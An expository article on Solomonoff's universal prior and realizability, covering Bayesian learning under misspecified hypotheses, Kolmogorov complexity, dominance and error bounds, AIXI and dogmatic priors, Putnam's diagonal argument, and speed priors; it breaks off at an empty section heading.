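# Universal priors and realizability: what a prior over all computable hypotheses guarantees, and what it costs

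## What is realizability, and how could one prior cover every hypothesis?

A universal prior assigns a positive starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard one in 1964 as part of a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence, now called Solomonoff induction. The prior is interesting largely because many theorems about a learner's eventual success assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption, called realizability, is often false, or at least impossible to check, outside textbook problems. A prior that covers everything computable seems to satisfy it automatically.

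### Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, its hypothesis class, and puts a weight on each. These starting weights are the prior. Every hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible observation. When an observation arrives, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. To forecast the next observation, the learner takes the weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats this as a way of pooling forecasters, in which those with better records get more weight in the final prediction.

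Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the data. Realizability is the assumption that the process producing the data is one of the hypotheses the prior covers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) requires only that the prior give the true environment some positive probability, so one in a billion is enough.

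### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A learner predicting flips of a fair coin has two hypotheses, "heads with chance 1/3" and "heads with chance 2/3", and starts by giving each half the weight. Neither matches the true chance of heads, which is 1/2.

A head has probability 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/3 under the other, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-leaning hypothesis and each tail halves them. If heads lead tails by $d$, the odds are $2^d$ to 1. A lead of seven gives odds of 128 to 1, so the learner is more than 99 per cent sure that the coin favours heads.

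A lead of seven is common, because the gap between heads and tails grows roughly as the square root of the number of flips. It is typically about 10 after 100 flips and about 100 after 10,000. The chance that the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses rises from about 48 per cent after 100 flips to about 94 per cent after 10,000.

The learner also never settles on either bias. The lead $d$ is a random walk, moving one step up or down per flip, and such a walk returns to zero over and over and eventually passes every level on both sides. At some point the learner will favour the heads bias by a million to one, later it will favour the tails bias by a million to one, and it will keep switching forever, though the waits tend to get longer. Its forecast for the next flip is near 2/3 or near 1/3 most of the time.

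The same effect occurs when the learner considers ranges of biases instead of two exact ones. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) included every bias towards heads beyond some fixed margin and every bias towards tails beyond the same margin. As the flips of a fair coin accumulate, the total posterior probability of the biases towards heads still goes to 0 or to 1, with a chance of one half each. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied the effect in biology, where Bayesian model selection can give spuriously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees.

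The swinging depends on a tie. As Autzen points out, if one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals, the posterior normally settles on that one. If the coin had a 0.6 chance of heads, the two-hypothesis learner would settle on "2/3". This is more stable than swinging, but it leaves the learner permanently sure of something false. Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability: stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and attempts to identify hidden variables or causal structure may fail.

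Suppose we add "heads with chance 1/2" to the list and give it one thousandth of the weight. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies its odds against either rival by 9/8. Over a thousand flips, this compounds to a factor of more than $10^{25}$ if heads and tails come up equally often, and a typical imbalance divides that by only about $10^5$. The low starting weight therefore hardly matters, as long as the right hypothesis is on the list.

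### Why a teacher should care

The same arithmetic applies when someone teaches a concept by example. Suppose a teacher labels photographs of mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous", and every rule in the learner's class uses only the colour of the cap, with some allowance for error. If the intended concept depends on the gills, more photographs will only shift probability from one colour rule to another, no matter how many the teacher adds. The learner may well end up confident in one of these rules. Its high posterior wouldn't show the teacher that the intended concept is missing, because the posterior only compares the rules in the class with each other.

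In statistical practice, the truth is probably missing from the set of hypotheses most of the time. Autzen quotes the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who said that in social science they had "never seen anything that comes close" to a model, written down in advance, that gets every systematic influence right.

Scientists often add a new hypothesis when the old ones look bad, but Bayes's rule has no step for this. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the rule specifies how to revise belief in a hypothesis the learner already holds, but not what weight to give one just invented to fit the data, or whether the old data should count in its favour. It would be cleaner to include every hypothesis from the start.

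A prior can give every hypothesis a positive weight, and keep the total at or below one, only if the hypotheses are countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. The first can get 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The mathematically possible assignments of probabilities are uncountable, so "every hypothesis" can't mean all of them. Computer programs are countable, because each is a finite string of bits, so a prior can give every program a positive weight.

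### Programs and their lengths

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple idealised computer, now called the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine when given a description of it as input. A universal machine can therefore run every program, much as an ordinary computer could with unlimited memory. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

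Once the language is fixed, program length gives a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each, one random and the other made up entirely of 9s. A one-line loop prints the second. For the first there is normally nothing much better than a program that contains all thousand digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine $U$ print $x$:

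$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

The subscript is a nuisance, since a string that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$'s language that runs on $U$. Any program for $V$ runs on $U$ with this interpreter in front of it, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on $x$.

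The constant can be large, however. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the constant is negligible for a string whose complexity is ten million bits, but far exceeds the complexity of a string at fifty bits. One can even build a universal machine on which a very complex string, picked in advance, has a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and would restrict attention to "natural" ones, though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Sterkenburg is more concerned, because the choice of machine can make an arbitrarily large difference for any particular sequence. The theorem is best read as a statement about long strings and two machines fixed beforehand.

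### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior turns program lengths into probabilities. Write $x$ for a finite string of bits, the data so far. Then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The formula adds up the weights of the programs whose output begins with $x$, where a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. To avoid counting the same program many times with useless bits on the end, the sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer yield $x$ if any bits are removed from the end.

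The weight $2^{-n}$ of an $n$-bit program is the probability that $n$ fair coin flips spell out that program. So $M(x)$ is the probability that the universal machine prints something beginning with $x$ when its input is a run of coin flips. If the flips gave the output directly, a string of a hundred 1s would have probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$, the same as any other string of that length. But if "print 1 forever" takes 20 bits, random *programs* produce a hundred 1s about once in a million tries.

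The learner predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability $M(x0)/M(x)$, where $x0$ is $x$ followed by a 0. Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs on some machine produce them. The program lengths in this example are invented, and a real universal machine has infinitely many such programs.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 8 | 16/4096 | 0 |
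| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 |
| Copy the rest of the input to the output (6 bits), followed by the input 010101 (6 bits) | 12 | 1/4096 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The total, $M(010101)$, is 18/4096. All of the first program's weight and half of the copying program's go to 0 as the next bit. Together these come to 16.5/4096, so the learner predicts 0 with probability 16.5/18, or about 92 per cent. If the alternation continues to twenty bits, the copying program has to contain all twenty and grows to 26 bits. The first program is still 8 bits long, so it outweighs the copying program by about 260,000 to 1.

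The copying program is the fair-coin hypothesis, because it outputs whatever random bits it receives. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, more generally, the first part of the input can instruct the machine to use the rest as a source of randomness, so the prior covers hypotheses involving chance as well as fixed patterns. Slightly longer programs turn fair flips into flips of a coin that lands heads one time in three. If the learner in the coin example had used Solomonoff's prior, its list would have included all three hypotheses.

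Rathmanner and Hutter also describe $M$ in a way that is closer to the Bayesian picture, as a weighted average of every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. Each hypothesis has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. The result agrees with the coin-flip version up to a constant factor. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, see this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest.

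Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so the probabilities of a next 0 and a next 1 can add up to less than one. An assignment like this is called a semimeasure. It is also impossible for a computer to calculate $M(x)$ exactly.

Solomonoff set out the idea in two papers. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) describes prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of the inputs a universal Turing machine needs to produce a sequence, and states that "few rigorous results are presented". Kolmogorov, in 1965, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in 1969, independently arrived at the same measure of complexity. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the prior rigorous in 1970 and 1971. His dissertation of January 1971, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*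 (Levin, 2010), contains the construction of a universal semimeasure.

### The proposal

A universal prior includes every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this class covers essentially any environment science has dealt with, since scientific models are precise rules and a program can follow precise rules. They call the class "complete in the sense that it already contains any reasonable hypothesis". On this view, nobody has to invent a new hypothesis partway through, and a teacher doesn't have to wonder whether the class contains the intended concept, provided some program can express it.

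Sterkenburg contrasts Solomonoff's proposal with the view of most Bayesians and most machine-learning theorists that every prior and every learning method rests on restrictive assumptions, which suit some situations and fail in others. The proposal makes only one such assumption, that a program could have produced the data, or at least the probabilities behind them. If that assumption holds, so does realizability.

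## What exactly does a universal prior guarantee?

A learner benefits little from considering the true hypothesis if its starting weight is so low that no realistic amount of data can raise it. For Solomonoff's prior, an inequality called dominance limits the harm a low starting weight can do. Most of the theorems about his method follow from dominance in a few lines.

### Dominance

Let $m$ be a computable hypothesis, so that $m(x)$ is the probability it gives to the data $x$, and let $K(m)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes these probabilities. Then, for every string $x$,

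$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(m)}\, m(x)$$

The proof uses the description of $M$ as a weighted average of all the hypotheses, in which $m$ has weight $2^{-K(m)}$. The average is a sum with no negative terms, so it is at least as large as the term for $m$ alone. (Since $M$ matches this average only up to a constant factor, a fixed number of bits should strictly go on top of $K(m)$, here and in every bound that follows.)

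In the example with three programs, the instruction to copy the input took 6 bits, so the fair-coin hypothesis has a complexity of 6. By dominance, $M$ gives a string of any length at least $2^{-6} = 1/64$ of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. For 010101, the hypothesis gives a probability of 1/64, so $M(010101)$ must be at least 1/4096, and the actual value was 18/4096. The hypothesis gives any particular run of a million flips a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and $M$ gives that run at least 1/64 as much.

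### From dominance to a limit on errors

To turn this into a statement about forecasts, we need a way of scoring them. Log loss charges a forecaster $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when something happens to which the forecast gave probability $p$. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit whatever happens, and a forecast of 1/1024 for the bit that then appears costs ten. The probability of a whole string is the product of the forecasts for its bits, so the charges add up to $\log_2(1/M(x))$ for the learner and to $\log_2(1/m(x))$ for someone who forecasts with $m$. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

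$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{m(x)} + K(m)$$

The learner's total loss exceeds that of $m$ by at most $K(m)$ bits, however long the string. Since $M$ is only a semimeasure, Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* rescales its forecasts for 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. This never lowers the probability of the bit that occurs, so the bound still holds.

Now suppose that the data really do come from $m$. In some round, $m$ gives the next bit a probability $y$ of being 1, and the learner gives it a probability $z$. The learner's expected extra charge for that round, measured with natural logarithms, is the relative entropy on the right-hand side below. Pinsker's inequality puts a floor under it:

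$$2(y-z)^2 \;\le\; y\ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

For a fair coin and a forecast of 2/3, the left side is 0.056 and the right side 0.059. The expected extra charges over all rounds add up to at most $K(m)$ bits, or $K(m)\ln 2$ in natural units, so

$$\text{expected value of } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(y_t-z_t)^2 \;\le\; \frac{K(m)\ln 2}{2}$$

Solomonoff published this bound in 1978, fourteen years after his original papers. If $K(m)$ is 100 bits, the right side is about 35. The learner who knew only the biases 1/3 and 2/3 was off by about 1/6 on most flips of the fair coin, so its squared errors would add up to 35 in about 1,250 flips. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the universal learner's forecasts converge to those of $m$ with probability one.

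If $m$ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence and has no loss on it. The learner's total loss on that sequence is therefore at most $K(m)$ bits. Each time the learner gives the right bit a probability below one half, it loses more than one bit, so this can happen at most $K(m)$ times. If a 300-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the learner will give the wrong digit the higher probability at most 300 times, however long it keeps predicting.

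No other prior could do much better on all sequences. Most sequences that consist of $k$ arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever have a complexity of about $k$, and any method gets half of the first $k$ bits wrong when averaged over all such sequences. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) uses a counting argument to conclude that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to $K(m)$ is unavoidable. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) points out that a sufficiently poor universal machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

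### Reliability and optimality

The squared-error bound holds on average over data drawn from $m$, while the log-loss bound holds for every string, whatever its source. Sterkenburg uses this difference to separate two guarantees that are easy to confuse.

Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability one, whenever the data come from a hypothesis in the class. Solomonoff's method is reliable for every computable source. This guarantee still assumes that the data come from a computable source, which is hard to evaluate. Sterkenburg recalls a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knew, was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

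The forecasting methods people can use are computable, whether or not nature is, so we can state optimality by treating each computable hypothesis as a rival forecaster and asking how far behind it the learner can fall. If the learner starts with weight $w$ on a rival, its total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits on every finite sequence. This again follows from the dominance inequality and doesn't require realizability. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could show that induction always succeeds, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Demski and Garrabrant similarly conclude that the prior assumes that all possible algorithms are computable, which is weaker than assuming that the world is.

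The value of an optimality guarantee depends on which forecasters the learner is compared with. The learner with two false biases also has this guarantee. It started with half its weight on each, so it never falls more than one bit behind the better of the two. But over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, where heads and tails typically differ by about 100, the better of the two loses about 10,800 bits. Forecasting 1/2 every time loses only 10,000, so the learner does about 800 bits worse than an obvious forecaster missing from its list.

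With a universal prior, the list of hypotheses contains every computable forecaster, so the learner can predict well even when the truth is not on the list. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute, so no hypothesis on the list has exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, is still on the list, and its program is very short. Over $n$ flips it loses about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits more than someone who knows the bias, or between six and seven bits over 10,000 flips. The universal learner's extra loss is at most that much plus the length of the program for Laplace's rule, so its extra loss per flip goes to zero.

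If no program predicts a sequence better than chance, the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as chance. Sterkenburg notes that optimality does not imply that the learner converges wherever a rival does. A rival can converge on the right answers so slowly that its total loss is infinite, and the bound then allows the learner to keep making mistakes at longer and longer intervals.

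### The timing of the errors

All of these bounds limit the total error but don't determine when the errors occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* notes that after a fixed number of observations, the bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

To see how a late error can happen, suppose the true hypothesis $m$ is deterministic and a second program copies $m$ until round $T$, then outputs the opposite bit. The second program needs only the code for $m$, a description of $T$ and a few fixed instructions, so it is about $K(T)$ bits longer than the code for $m$. The two make the same predictions until round $T$, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights. Just before round $T$, the second program therefore still has about $2^{-K(T)}$ times the weight of $m$.

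$K(T)$ is smaller when $T$ is easier to describe. Most numbers around a million take at least 20 bits, but 1,000,000 takes fewer because "ten to the sixth" describes it briefly. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a run of 1,000,000 ones with a run of 982,093. If the first number took 12 bits to describe and the second 25 (these lengths are invented), the learner would give a zero a probability of roughly one in 4,000 after the first run and one in 33 million after the second. The 2007 paper proves more generally that, on a computable sequence, the learner gives the wrong bit in round $n$ a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a factor that depends on the sequence but not on $n$.

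The paper concedes that this looks odd but says it makes some sense. For example, engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The spikes are also limited, since the values of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all $n$ add up to at most one. A learner that has lost count of its observations would average over many possible values of $n$, which flattens the spikes.

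A departing program can also be the true one. A source might emit ones for a billion rounds and then switch to the digits of π. The total bound covers this, because the complexity of the source includes the switch, but most of the errors will come after a billion rounds of perfect prediction. What the past does offer is a tighter bound on the errors still to come. In the version that Rathmanner and Hutter give, the expected future error after $n$ observations is at most

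$$\bigl(K(m \mid x) + K(n)\bigr)\ln 2$$

again up to a constant, where $K(m \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $m$ when it has the past data $x$ as an extra input. Their example is a complex image, with a description of about a million bits, that appears over and over. The total bound allows about a million errors. Once the learner has seen the image, a program only needs to repeat it, and the bound on future errors drops to a handful. If the future has little to do with the past, $K(m \mid x)$ stays close to $K(m)$ and the past is of little help.

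Someone who needs a good average over a long run can accept these limits, but they are a bigger problem for someone who depends on one particular forecast, especially if something is choosing when the error happens, as in the argument about adversarial hypotheses.

### From good predictions to good actions

In simple bets, good forecasts lead to good decisions. Hutter describes a game in which a dealer rolls one of two dice, choosing between them by a fixed rule. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. The player pays \$3 a round and gets \$5 back for naming the colour correctly. A player who knows the dealer's rule and always names the likelier colour is right two times in three and wins an average of 33 cents a round. A Solomonoff learner that names whichever colour it finds likelier will make more mistakes, but Hutter proves that the number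 of extra mistakes grows only as the square root of the number the informed player makes. The learner's average winnings therefore also approach 33 cents a round.

The dealer's choice of die does not depend on the player's guesses. In most decisions, what the learner does affects what it sees next, and AIXI is the extension of Solomonoff's method to this case. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. In each round AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. With $n$ as the last round, its choice in round $k$ is

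$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\sum_{o_n r_n}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_n)\!\!\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n}\!\! 2^{-\text{length}(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior over environments, which gives weight $2^{-\text{length}(q)}$ to every program $q$ that outputs these observations and rewards when given these actions. The bracket is the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and choose the best action at each step, assuming that AIXI will also choose well later.

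By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that this does not mean AIXI gets the highest reward in each environment, and Demski and Garrabrant call the result "fairly trivial" because it is essentially the definition of AIXI. Researchers had hoped for a stronger guarantee, and according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), there was a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

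*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can fail. Suppose an agent has two levers, A and B. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1 per pull, lever B gives 0.9, and rewards always lie between 0 and 1. We can add one more hypothesis to any universal prior. Under this hypothesis, everything has the same probability as under the original prior as long as the agent pulls only A, but after the first pull of B the reward is 0 forever. We give this hypothesis a weight of 0.5 and scale the original prior down to a total of 0.005. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the mixture is also a universal prior, and some universal machine generates it.

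While the agent pulls A, the new hypothesis and the original prior make identical predictions, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. Even if pulling B had the maximum reward of 1 under the original prior, its value under the mixture would be 1/101, or just under 0.01. Lever A is worth more than that, so the agent never pulls B and never learns that the new hypothesis is wrong about it. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they prove that one exists for any computable way of behaving, provided the agent expects that behaviour to keep yielding more than some small amount of reward.

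Realizability holds in this example because a pair of levers is a computable environment, and the prediction bounds hold too. Replacing the original prior with the dogmatic one adds less than eight bits to a forecaster's total log loss over an unlimited future, and the agent correctly predicts lever A's reward. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. A poor prior therefore adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent miss most of its reward in every round.

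Leike and Hutter say that we should consider such machines unnatural, which again raises the question of what counts as natural. One could require the machine and some reference machine to have short interpreters for each other, but that leaves open which reference machine to choose. This test might not exclude the dogmatic machine either. With the numbers above, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is also short if the enforced behaviour is simple. AIXI also has problems that don't depend on contrived machines. Leike and Hutter cite earlier work by Laurent Orseau showing that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They attribute the underlying problem to discounting, because an agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them before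 it has explored enough to correct its prior.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds periods of forced exploration, which make its average shortfall from the best achievable value go to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. However, it will take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

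Both results assume that the true environment is in the class. Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing optimality results for AIXI's actions need this assumption, and that nobody knows whether AIXI does well without it. The argument that prediction doesn't need realizability is hard to extend to actions, because it compares forecasters on the same data, and two agents that act differently will usually see different data.

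## Can any learner that runs on a computer keep the guarantee?

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a short proof that no other computable method can learn every computable sequence either, as part of a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam wanted a method to detect every computable pattern eventually and to be computable itself, and showed that no method can do both.

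### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any program that reads the bits so far and computes a probability that the next bit is 1, we can build a sequence by running the program before each new bit. If the program gives 1 a probability below one half, we write a 1. Otherwise we write a 0.

The forecaster never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that appears, so its log loss is at least one bit in every round. But the sequence is computable, because the instructions for writing it down are a program. Another forecaster that runs this program predicts every bit and has zero log loss.

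Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. Before any data, it assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so the construction makes the first bit 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1. This returns the probability to 1/2, so the third bit is 0, which lowers it to 2/5 and makes the fourth bit 1. The resulting sequence, 010101..., defeats Laplace's rule because the rule only counts ones and zeros and ignores their order.

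We could repair the rule by mixing it with the hypothesis "alternate forever". The mixture would learn this sequence quickly, but the mixture is also a program, so the construction yields another sequence that defeats it. The same happens after any number of repairs.

Suppose a computable Bayesian learner gave some positive weight $w$ to the sequence built against it. By dominance, its total loss on that sequence could not exceed $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. But its loss grows without limit, so $w$ must be zero. The hypothesis class of every computable learner therefore leaves out at least one computable hypothesis, and realizability fails if that hypothesis is true. The missing hypothesis needn't be complicated, because its program is just the learner's program plus a few more instructions.

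A computer can list all programs, but it can't average over all computable hypotheses, because the average should include only programs that always produce a next forecast. Some programs run forever without producing one, and no general procedure can identify all of them. If one could, the average would be computable, and Putnam's construction would defeat it.

### Letting in the programs that stop

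Solomonoff and Levin admitted all programs, so they did not have to pick out the ones that never stop producing output. A program that does stop gives only a semimeasure. But because every program is allowed, a computer can list all the resulting semimeasures. A suitable weighted average of them is a semimeasure of the same kind, so the enlarged class has a universal member.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate $M(x)$ from below. The procedure runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-n}$ to a running total whenever a program of length $n$ finishes printing $x$. The total never falls, and it tends to $M(x)$. But a program that has not yet printed $x$ may still do so, so nobody can tell how far the total is from $M(x)$.

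A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall even while both totals rise. In the earlier example, three programs produced 010101. If the search finds the copying program first, the forecast for a 0 is 50 per cent. If it then finds "print 010101, then 1s forever", the forecast drops to 25 per cent. When it finds "alternate forever", the forecast rises to 92 per cent. More computing made the forecast worse before making it better, and a real search always has infinitely many programs left to find.

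Forecasts of this kind are limit-computable, meaning that a computation converges to the right value but never reveals how close it is. Leike and Hutter proved that Solomonoff's forecasts are limit-computable and that no computation can approach them all from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof of the negative half. Suppose a computation could approach every forecast from below. Then if the forecast for a 1 exceeded one half, we would find out after a finite wait. So we could build a sequence like this:

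1. Consider longer and longer runs of 1s, and check the forecasts after all of them in parallel until one forecast for a 1 exceeds one half. This must happen, because "1 forever" is computable and Solomonoff's learner converges on it.
2. End the run at that point and write a 0.
3. Begin a new run of 1s after the 0, and repeat.

The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner predicts a 1 with probability greater than one half just before every 0. The learner therefore never converges on the sequence, which contradicts its guarantee.

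Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to one leaves them limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that deleting the contributions of the programs that stop can instead make the forecasts not even limit-computable for some universal machines, because the calculation would have to determine which programs keep printing forever.

Someone using a limit-computable forecaster has to decide in each round when to stop computing and announce a number. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make this decision, the announced forecasts are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. Otherwise, a computer can't produce the forecasts.

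More powerful machines don't help, because the builder of the sequence can use them too. With a device that reported whether any given program ever stops, a learner could compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, but Putnam's construction would then work for sequences that need the same device. (Researchers designed reflective oracles, which answer at random where a fixed answer would cause a contradiction, to block this step.)

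Sterkenburg also doubts that using semimeasures gains much. If we accept an incomputable learner, we could use the plain average over computable hypotheses, which has proper probabilities and rests on a more natural assumption about the data.

### Cutting off length and time

A computable learner has to leave out some computable hypotheses, but its designer can choose which. The most direct way is to limit the length and running time of programs. For example, the learner could admit only forecasting programs of up to 1,000 bits, require each to produce its $n$th forecast within $n^2$ steps, and permanently exclude any that miss a deadline. This learner is computable because it runs finitely many programs, each with a time limit, but with about $10^{301}$ candidates it is hardly practical.

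The guarantee covers only programs that stay within both limits. These programs keep their full weight, so dominance still holds for them, and the loss bound and the convergence theorem follow as before.

Putnam's construction gives an example of a program this learner leaves out. To generate the sequence that defeats the learner, a program has to state the length and time limits, run all the candidates, and output the bit to which the learner assigns the lower probability. That probably takes fewer than 1,000 bits. If so, the program is within the length limit and must be excluded because it is too slow. It does have to run every other candidate to produce a single bit. Even a generous length limit therefore leaves out short programs that need a lot of time.

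The cap on length also has to apply only to the program, not to the random bits the universal machine reads. If it counts those bits, it will rule out hypotheses about chance as well, because the copying program needs another bit of input for every bit of data. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a fixed program length to make a related prior finitely computable.

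### Speed priors

The prior can give programs less weight the longer they run, instead of imposing a deadline. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the speed prior, in 2002. The principle behind it, which he states in *The New AI*, is that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than time $t$ to compute should be at most inversely proportional to $t$.

The speed prior comes from a search in phases. Phase $i$ runs every program of length $\ell \le i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program is allowed. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program that takes $t$ steps to print the data contributes $2^{-2\ell}/t$ to Schmidhuber's prior. They also propose a variant in which it contributes $2^{-\ell}/t$, so that doubling the running time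 halves the contribution, as does adding one bit of length.

Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 20 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps (about a trillion). The other is 40 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the long, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ |
| Schmidhuber | $2^{-80}$ | $2^{-90}$ |
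| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-60}$ | $2^{-50}$ |

Schmidhuber's prior still favours the short program here, because it charges twice for length. The variant favours the fast one.

Neither prior drops any program, but a program's weight shrinks as the data get longer, because printing more data takes more time. In the variant, the learner's total loss on the output of a program of length $\ell$ is at most $\ell + \log_2 t$ bits, where $t$ is the time the program has needed so far. If a 100-bit program needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the learner loses at most about 140 bits over the first million bits of data. If the program needs $2^n$ steps, the bound is $100 + n$ bits. Giving every bit probability one half loses only $n$ bits, so the guarantee is empty for programs this slow.

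Filan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sources that involve chance as well. It covers any source whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the data. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of $L$ over $n$ rounds, the expected extra loss of the learner is at most

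$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

where $D_n$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. When the source is deterministic, $L$ is zero and the learner makes at most a logarithmic number of errors. Solomonoff's learner makes at most a fixed number. A logarithmic bound lets the errors go on forever, though they must become rarer on average.

For Schmidhuber's own prior, the same authors prove the bound only for deterministic sequences, and in 2016 they left open whether it holds for sequences generated by chance. Those are harder because the copying program must contain all $n$ coin flips to reproduce them. The prior penalizes length twice, so the program's weight is about $2^{-2n}$, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives the flips a probability of $2^{-n}$. This program alone therefore can't establish the dominance inequality.

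Both priors are computable. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's takes at most exponential time and the variant at most doubly exponential time, and that neither is computable in polynomial time. Putnam's construction explains why a learner that covers every polynomial-time hypothesis can't itself run in polynomial time. If it made all its forecasts in polynomial time, the sequence built against it would also be computable in polynomial time, and the learner would fail on that sequence in every round.

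Penalising running time also changes which of two equally successful programs the learner favours. Suppose the true program is slow, and a faster program has agreed with it so far but will diverge later. Under Solomonoff's prior, their relative weights stay fixed while they agree. Under a speed prior, the faster program's relative weight grows as the gap in running time widens, even though the data haven't favoured it. This could be useful if the slow programs are the dangerous ones. Whether computable approximations still contain adversarial hypotheses is a separate question.

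### Neth's dilemma

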